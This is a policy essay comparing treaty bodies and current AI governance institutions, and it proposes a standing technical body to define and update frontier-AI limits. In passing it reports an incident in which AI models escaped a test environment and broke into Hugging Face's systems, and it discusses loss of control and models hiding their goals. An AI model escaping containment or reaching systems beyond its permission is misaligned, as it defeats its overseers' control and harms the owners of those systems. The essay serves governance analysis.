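The Wassenaar Arrangement still partly works. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) describes an update to EU export controls that included decisions the arrangement's members took in 2025. The arrangement also gave governments a place to discuss the new controls before adopting them at home. A technical body can therefore be useful during a political deadlock if its experts keep drafting definitions for governments to copy. But each government can then change its copy, so governments will need to keep comparing their versions.

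### Signs that a body is failing

These cases suggest four signs that an outsider could look for:

| Sign | What to count | Example | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parties do not act on findings | The share of findings that led to a decision by the deadline | Two of ten chemicals listed under the Rotterdam Convention in 2025 | Parties accept the facts but have other good reasons to wait |
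| Terms stay "under review" | The time since a party asked for a definition | Rotterdam voting rules, still unsettled 21 years after the treaty took effect | The evidence is too thin for a definition |
| Every party already meets the limits | The number of plans that anyone changed because of a limit | The ABM Treaty's original limit of two sites, when neither country still wanted a large system | The limit is meant for future systems |
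| Members act outside the body | The number of national rules on matters the body should cover | Export controls on quantum computers and chips | The agreement allows members to be stricter |

The third sign is easy to misread because full compliance looks like success. Podvig and Woolf note that by 1972 both countries had already recognised that missile defences were expensive and worked poorly. The 40-hour limit in the example clause would also have no immediate effect, but at the current pace the best public models would reach it within a few months. The limit can then be judged by whether developers change their plans or the parties raise it.

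Outsiders can count disputed meanings and blocked decisions only if the body keeps a public register of its findings, the parties' deadlines for responding, and how they responded. The Standing Consultative Commission worked in secret, so even a well-informed citizen could not have known which questions were still open.

### What the remedies cost

Voting is the most direct remedy. Suppose that each of the Rotterdam Convention's 167 parties independently has a 99% chance of accepting a listing. The chance that all of them accept it is

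0.99¹⁶⁷ ≈ 19%

whereas a three-quarters majority would be almost certain. In practice objections cluster around shared interests, but the calculation shows how much power unanimity gives to a very small minority.

If decisions are made by vote, countries that expect to lose may leave or never join. Voting can also make existing members reluctant to admit new ones. When Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan were due to join Russia as successors to the Soviet Union in the ABM Treaty, some American critics feared losing votes by four to one. A narrow win can settle less than it seems to, as with the UN's 27–25 vote on cannabis.

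Publishing findings does not directly cause members to leave, and it helps governments that want to act alone. For example, a country can refuse asbestos imports whether or not the treaty lists asbestos. But publicity has not persuaded the countries that block the listing, and it can make private talks harder. *Arms Control Discourse* argues that public accusations of Soviet cheating made it harder for the Standing Consultative Commission to hold useful talks in the early 1980s. A reasonable compromise would be to discuss a finding privately for a fixed period, perhaps 45 days, and then publish it with any dissent.

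A group of willing countries can act without the rest, but it cannot bind those outside. This matters less if the group controls something that outsiders need. For example, countries that make advanced chips can restrict sales without every buyer's consent. But an agreement not to train dangerous models is much weaker if a country with a leading laboratory stays out.

A court could settle what a word such as "develop" means while accepting the body's technical findings. The American–Russian arms treaties never gave an outside body this power, so there is little experience to learn from. Powerful states have also ignored rulings they disliked. The United States rejected the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on Nicaragua, and China rejected a tribunal's 2016 ruling on the South China Sea. Arbitrators with a 60-day deadline would suit AI better than a court that takes years, but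 compulsory arbitration would probably keep some important states from signing.

### The United States and China

Voting would do little to resolve disputes in an agreement between only these two countries, since every disagreement would be a tie. In a larger agreement, the other members could outvote one of them, but that country could then leave, putting much of the world's frontier AI development outside the agreement.

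A group of willing countries led by Washington would have trouble gaining China's trust. China is not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement, and many of the newer export controls are aimed at it. *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (Chen and Tozzi, 2026), for instance, urges the United States to rally its partners to keep chipmaking equipment from China's military programmes. If the same countries wrote the definitions for an AI agreement, China would have good reason to suspect that the definitions served the same aim. It could set up a rival group with its own definitions.

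A private commission like the one of 1972 looks more promising, if it has a joint technical staff. Much of the evidence about a secret training run would come from intelligence or company records, which neither government would want to publish. But the missile dispute shows the harm in withholding too much, so the rules should require an accuser to identify at least the model or data centre, the approximate dates and the clause in question. The staff could then test the model or inspect the records, and report the facts separately from each government's reading of the clause.

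Because deadlock favours the looser reading, the two countries would also need a rule to follow until they agree. The rule could apply the stricter reading to both countries for 90 days. If one government thought a limit covered a thousand copies of a model working together, and the other thought it covered only a single copy, both would have to treat the thousand copies as covered for those 90 days. A government with few such systems could abuse this rule to slow its rival, so the technical staff should first have to confirm that the stricter reading is plausible, and each side should be able to invoke the rule only twice a year.

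Neither government is likely to accept even a temporary loss unless it gets something in return elsewhere in the relationship. Gorbachev gave up a radar because he wanted an arms treaty. China might accept an unwelcome interpretation of an AI limit in return for easier access to chips, but American officials who see chip controls as essential to national security may refuse to offer that access.

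## How existing AI bodies compare

The United States and China have no joint commission of this kind for AI. But since 2023, governments and companies have set up several bodies that each do part of a standing technical body's work. One can prompt a legal investigation of a model, another tests models, and two write reports for governments, but none can change a limit on frontier AI.

### The EU's scientific panel

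The Scientific Panel under the EU's AI Act has the strongest legal position. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). None may work for an AI provider. According to the Commission, most are academics, at most three come from any one country, and their expertise includes testing models and measuring compute. They advise the AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models.

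Article 90 of the Act lets the panel send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk in the EU, or when a model seems to warrant the stricter duties for systemic risk, even if it is below the compute threshold. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission may then demand documents or evaluate the model, if necessary with access to the source code, and it can appoint panel members to help, but it doesn't have to act. An alert is therefore stronger than TEAP's advice, because it can start a legal process, but weaker than the WHO's medical findings on drugs, which governments have to accept.

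The panel does not seem to have used this power yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, which describes the panel's work up to 23 November 2026, mentions no alert. The panel held a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, then contributed questions to the Commission's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission asked both companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment and what they had changed as a result. In late November the panel was still deciding the scope of its first projects.

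An alert would have added little in this case because the Commission was already investigating. The power to issue alerts will matter more when the panel is worried about a model that the Commission has overlooked or would prefer to leave alone.

A bigger weakness is that the Act has few rules for models still in testing. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises *New York Times* reporting that it was unclear how the Act could be enforced in this case, because it generally exempts testing before a model's release. The AI Office's safety unit also had only about 40 people. A panel attached to the Act would struggle with the example clause, which applies well before release.

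### The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts from all regions. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 to assess existing research without telling governments what to do. The panel has no right to examine companies' models.

The UN scientific panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) lists its seven areas, which range from the science of AI to agriculture, human rights and child safety. With so much to cover, the panel can give only limited attention to the wording of a capability threshold.

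The report also shows how quickly such work can date. It found that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to Reuters' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026). That implies growth over a year of between

2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3 and 2^(12/4) = 8

times. Less than five months later, METR's figure of 3.6 months implied tenfold growth, above the top of the panel's range. The two may cover different periods, so the panel wasn't necessarily wrong when it wrote, but a government that relied on its range would have expected slower progress than METR then measured.

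The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can work faster when it has a narrow question. In September, it published a brief on the Hugging Face incident, which had happened about two months earlier. The brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts by itself. An agreed definition would be useful because governments now use the term in many documents, but this one still needs a number for "reliably". If users tell an AI system to stop a million times a day and it does so 99.9% of the time, it still fails to stop a thousand times a day.

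Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, says the incident happened because the AI agents had a misaligned goal, were capable enough to pursue it, and worked in an environment that did not stop them. A technical body could organize its measurements around these three conditions. Testers can measure capability, and inspectors can check the environment by examining a company's security. Nobody has a dependable way to measure a model's goals, particularly if the model hides them.

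The International AI Safety Report is older and has a narrower focus. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published in February 2026. They review published evidence and have no special access to models. The report has probably done more than any other document to give governments a common vocabulary, but it sets no thresholds.

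Bengio also chairs this report and is a member of the EU panel. This overlap makes it easier for the three groups to use terms consistently. It also makes their agreement weaker evidence, because all three may recommend a test that one influential expert is too confident in.

### The measurement network and the industry's forum

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science started in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. It has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. Its members have tested models together to compare their testing methods. The network has no power over companies, so each institute negotiates its own access to models, usually through voluntary agreements.

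The network's role may grow under the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026. The declaration, reproduced by the Government of the Netherlands (2026), promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models. The signatories recognised that the network could make methods and results more comparable. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and a public repository. This is similar to the pre-treaty trial that seismologists ran in Geneva, because outsiders could compare results and see which methods give different results.

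The declaration sets no deadlines. Of the network's ten members, only Britain, Canada, France and Japan signed it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, but Google and Meta did not. Developers promised to support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording would allow a company that already redacts most of the evidence behind an outside assessment to keep doing so.

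The Frontier Model Forum is the industry's own technical body. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes technical briefs, including the one on thresholds in which it acknowledged the weakness of compute limits, and helps members share information about safety problems. Its members have full access to their own models, which no outside body has. But the companies fund the forum, and it cannot make any of them adopt its advice. In a two-chamber body, it would belong only in the first chamber.

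### The White House Accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and board scrutiny. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that one aim is to protect against AI systems accessing computers they should not reach. The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as instructions to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

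The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company must do. By 31 December, it will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. By 31 January 2027, the company will have "minimum internal standards" for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

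Each company writes its own minimum standards, so there may be six different minimums, as happened after Seoul, when each company decided for itself what "severe" meant. The order of the deadlines makes this worse, because a company must hire its auditor a month before it needs to have any standards. It can therefore choose an auditor first and then decide what the auditor will check.

The December commitments leave several terms open:

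- "Model safety" could mean that a model refuses dangerous requests, that it cannot escape from a test, or that thieves cannot steal it. A team that monitored only the first would satisfy the wording.
- "External auditor" could mean an accounting firm, a security company or a specialist such as METR. The commitments do not specify what access the auditor gets or whether anyone outside the company will read the results.
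- "Minimum" has no reference point. If a company's standard is to test every new model for cyberattack skills, an auditor can confirm that the test took place, even if the model did alarmingly well on it.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks "who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, although Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would presumably benefit from rules that favour accredited auditors. Financial auditors work to accounting standards that their clients did not write, and since 2002 a board created by the US Congress has inspected the firms that audit public companies. The accord has no such independent standards and no board to inspect its auditors. In September President Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times. This board could compare the six companies' standards and publish a common version if it had technical staff.

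Even the accord's title is now ambiguous. "Superintelligence" used to mean AI far beyond human ability, but the president has told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". A future law on "super intelligence" could therefore apply to a handful of models or to all AI systems, including spam filters, and its drafters would have to specify which.

### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

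Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during the British presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good.

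The G20 includes both the United States and China, which gives the compact an advantage over the measurement network. Governments could also agree to the guardrails easily because they are so broad, but for the same reason the guardrails would need a technical body to make them precise. "AI does what we want", for example, leaves open whose wishes count and how often a model may disobey.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Those standards could matter more than the compact's general principles. They should appear before the companies' deadline of 31 January, so the six signatories of the White House Accord could base their minimum standards on a common draft, though they don't have to.

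### What the bodies can and cannot do

The table leaves out the Manchester Compact, which so far has no institution to assess.

| Task | EU panel | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | Measurement network | Frontier Model Forum | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Define terms | Advises the Commission | Offers definitions that nobody has to use | Offers definitions that nobody has to use | Only for test methods | Suggests wording to members | Left to each company |
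| Write capability thresholds | Can advise | No | No | No | Can suggest them to members | Left to each company |
| Test models | If the Commission appoints members to help | No | No | Yes, where its institutes have access | Members test their own | Possibly, through auditors |
| Keep compute thresholds current | Can advise, and flag models below the limit | No | No | No | Can advise | No threshold in the December commitments |
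| Change a binding limit | No, but the Commission can | No | No | No | No | No |
| Keep industry from deciding | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, its members are public bodies | No | No, companies choose their auditors |
| Settle disputes about meaning | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Existing bodies provide plenty of expert advice, but almost none can turn it into a new limit or decide between two readings of an old one. In the EU, the Commission can change the compute threshold and the courts can interpret the law, but neither has authority over an agreement that includes the United States or China.

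### Is AI too different from the ozone layer?

Much of the case for a standing technical body rests on the Montreal Protocol, but critics can point out that its experts had the advantages of settled science and only a few producers to deal with.

The science behind the Montreal Protocol looks settled partly because of hindsight. When governments signed the protocol in September 1987, scientists were still working out what caused the ozone hole over Antarctica. The first version required only a partial cut in the main ozone-depleting chemicals. The parties moved to a complete phase-out in the early 1990s as the evidence improved, with help from their own experts.

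But ozone scientists did have something that AI researchers lack, which was a common scale. They could rate each chemical by how much ozone a tonne of it destroys compared with a tonne of CFC-11. On the protocol's scale, halon 1301 rates 10 and the refrigerant HCFC-22 rates 0.055, so a tonne of halon does as much damage as

10 / 0.055 ≈ 182

tonnes of the refrigerant. Nobody can say how much skill at cyberattacks is as dangerous as a given amount of help with a biological weapon. Expected harm could serve as the common scale in principle, but the estimates by Anterola and colleagues show how far off that is for biology.

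The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute found "significant limitations" in current safety methods, and no reliable proof that they will work on more powerful systems. This makes AI safeguards harder to rely on than the destruction of CFCs, which ozone officials could assume was permanent.

Without a settled science of AI risk, a technical body can still agree on test methods and report how large their errors are. The UN panel pointed out in July that governments need evidence to act, but that it may be too late once the evidence is clear. That is a reason to set up the measurements early, but it doesn't determine where the limit should be. The parties will have to choose one with much less help from science than the ozone negotiators had.

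On the number of producers, frontier AI looks surprisingly similar to the ozone case. One company, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and today only a few companies can train the most capable models. The similarity may not last, because training gets cheaper. Suppose that a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion to train today. If the compute needed falls 2.8-fold a year and chip prices stay the same, a similar model would cost

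$1 billion / 2.8³ ≈ $46 million

after three years, which hundreds of companies could afford. A chemical plant did not become twenty times cheaper every three years. An AI body therefore has a few years in which it can deal with a handful of developers, and this is perhaps the best argument for starting before the science is ready.

### Would the great powers accept an outside body?

The American government currently opposes an international agreement on AI. The Canadian Press reported in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) that 20 countries called for stronger oversight in September 2026, while the United States was rejecting any push to regulate AI. The European Commission is still pursuing an agreement. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises a *Financial Times* report that the Commission sees a better chance of one since the Democrats won both chambers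 of Congress in November.

A new majority in the US House of Representatives would have no vote on treaties. A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if every senator votes, and even then the president decides whether to ratify it. Congress could do more through ordinary laws, such as one requiring common standards for the accord's auditors, though the president could veto them.

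The objection is much stronger against a body that decides than against one that measures. The Cold War seismologists in Geneva could keep working together partly because their group accused nobody. Powerful states also take part in bodies that are not based on a treaty. After the 2008 financial crisis, the G20 set up the Financial Stability Board, which includes the United States and China. It coordinates standards for banks and other financial firms, and each member decides how to put them into national law.

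Companies sometimes make commitments that their governments have not. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Paris Declaration although the United States did not, and both must answer the European Commission's questions if they want to sell in Europe. An outside body could therefore influence much of the American industry without the US government's consent. It would have far less influence over a Chinese developer that sells mainly at home, or over a government laboratory. If either were close to automating AI research, American companies would have a good argument for ignoring the body too.

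### Could a premature standard make things worse?

A bad test can do more harm once it becomes official. Developers train their models to pass it, regulators build procedures around it, and everyone who has spent money on compliance has a reason to keep it. The IAEA's 8 kg figure and the MTOPS unit for computers both outlived the knowledge behind them, and AI tests wear out much faster. If a new set of tasks can measure models with up to 16 times the time horizon of today's best, they will exhaust it after four doublings. At METR's current rate that takes

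4 × 3.6 = 14.4 months

which is less time than many standards committees need to approve a text.

The six companies in the White House Accord will have standards by the end of January, whether or not anyone else does, and auditors will start working to them. Those standards will shape what people expect of a reasonable developer, and a later international body would have to argue against them. Waiting for a better common standard would therefore probably mean relying on several private ones, which would also be imperfect and which outsiders may not be able to read.

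The body can reduce the risk by standardising the method before the pass mark. Rules on how many attempts a model gets, which tools it has, who chooses the tasks and how testers report errors will probably stay useful after the tasks are obsolete. The tasks should have an expiry date, perhaps a year after publication, so that they stay in use only if someone decides to renew them. But a fixed number of attempts could also become a poor choice, for instance if developers start running thousands of copies of a model on each problem, and the body would then need to change it quickly.

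### Extending a body, linking several or founding a new one

Extending the EU panel would be the quickest way to get a body with real powers. The Commission already has legal authority to demand information, evaluate models and change the compute threshold. The EU could require the Commission to respond publicly to every qualified alert within, say, 30 days, and could amend the Act to cover dangerous models during development. Neither change would need a treaty, but the panel would still serve only one jurisdiction. China and the United States are unlikely to accept definitions written by experts the Commission appoints, and European governments worried about their own companies might resist stricter rules.

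The UN panel has members from every region and can claim to speak to all governments, but expanding its role to include decisions would require a mandate from those same governments, including those that oppose regulation. Asking it to define a few terms each year is more realistic, and the September brief suggests it could do this in a couple of months.

If the bodies were linked, they could divide the tasks. The UN panel could propose definitions, the measurement network could write and run the tests, and the Frontier Model Forum could supply technical evidence. Governments could put the results into their own rules, with the EU panel advising the Commission. Most of this could start in 2027. Members could also bring in others one at a time, for instance by inviting Chinese testers to a single joint exercise before offering China membership.

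The disadvantage is that nobody would be responsible for the final result. Suppose that a revised threshold has to pass through four bodies in turn and each has an 80% chance of finishing on time (an invented figure). If their delays are independent, the chance that all four do is

0.8⁴ ≈ 41%

Even if each takes only two months, the whole process takes eight. At the current rate, time horizons would more than quadruple in that period. The participants would need a small shared secretariat to keep the official text of each definition, set deadlines and publish who has missed them. Without it, the EU, Britain and the companies would soon use the same words to mean different things.

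A new body could have all the necessary powers from the start. In September 2026, leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission proposed exploring an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), is the closest any group of governments has come to asking for a standing technical body. Its signatories include Germany, Singapore, South Africa and Kazakhstan, but not the United States, China, Britain or France. It doesn't specify which thresholds would trigger a meeting or who would determine whether a model had crossed one.

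Canada, which signed the call, has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Karadeglija (2026), in *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, reported on 3 December that the AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants something set up very quickly. The name is similar to that of the Financial Stability Board, which Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, used to chair. If Canada intends to copy that model, the board could begin without ratification and include both great powers, but it could only recommend limits.

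A treaty body with binding powers, such as the Coalition Technical Body in Scher and colleagues' draft, would take much longer to set up. The International Atomic Energy Agency was founded in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it, which was fast for an organisation of its kind. The definitions negotiated at the start of an AI treaty would need rewriting by the time it came into force, so the drafters would need experts already at work long before the body legally existed.

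This favours linking the existing bodies first and later building an institution from their shared secretariat. If the secretariat spent 2027 maintaining one set of definitions and comparing test results, negotiators could then give it legal powers instead of designing a new body. The main danger is that governments would treat the network as sufficient and never grant those powers. They could guard against this by agreeing at the outset on a date, perhaps the end of 2028, by which they must either open negotiations on binding powers or publish their reasons for not doing so.

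The order would have to change if a serious incident made governments suddenly willing to sign a treaty. They would have no time to write a careful text, so they would probably adopt whatever was available. A secretariat with tested definitions could supply one. Otherwise, the text might come from the companies' own minimum standards.
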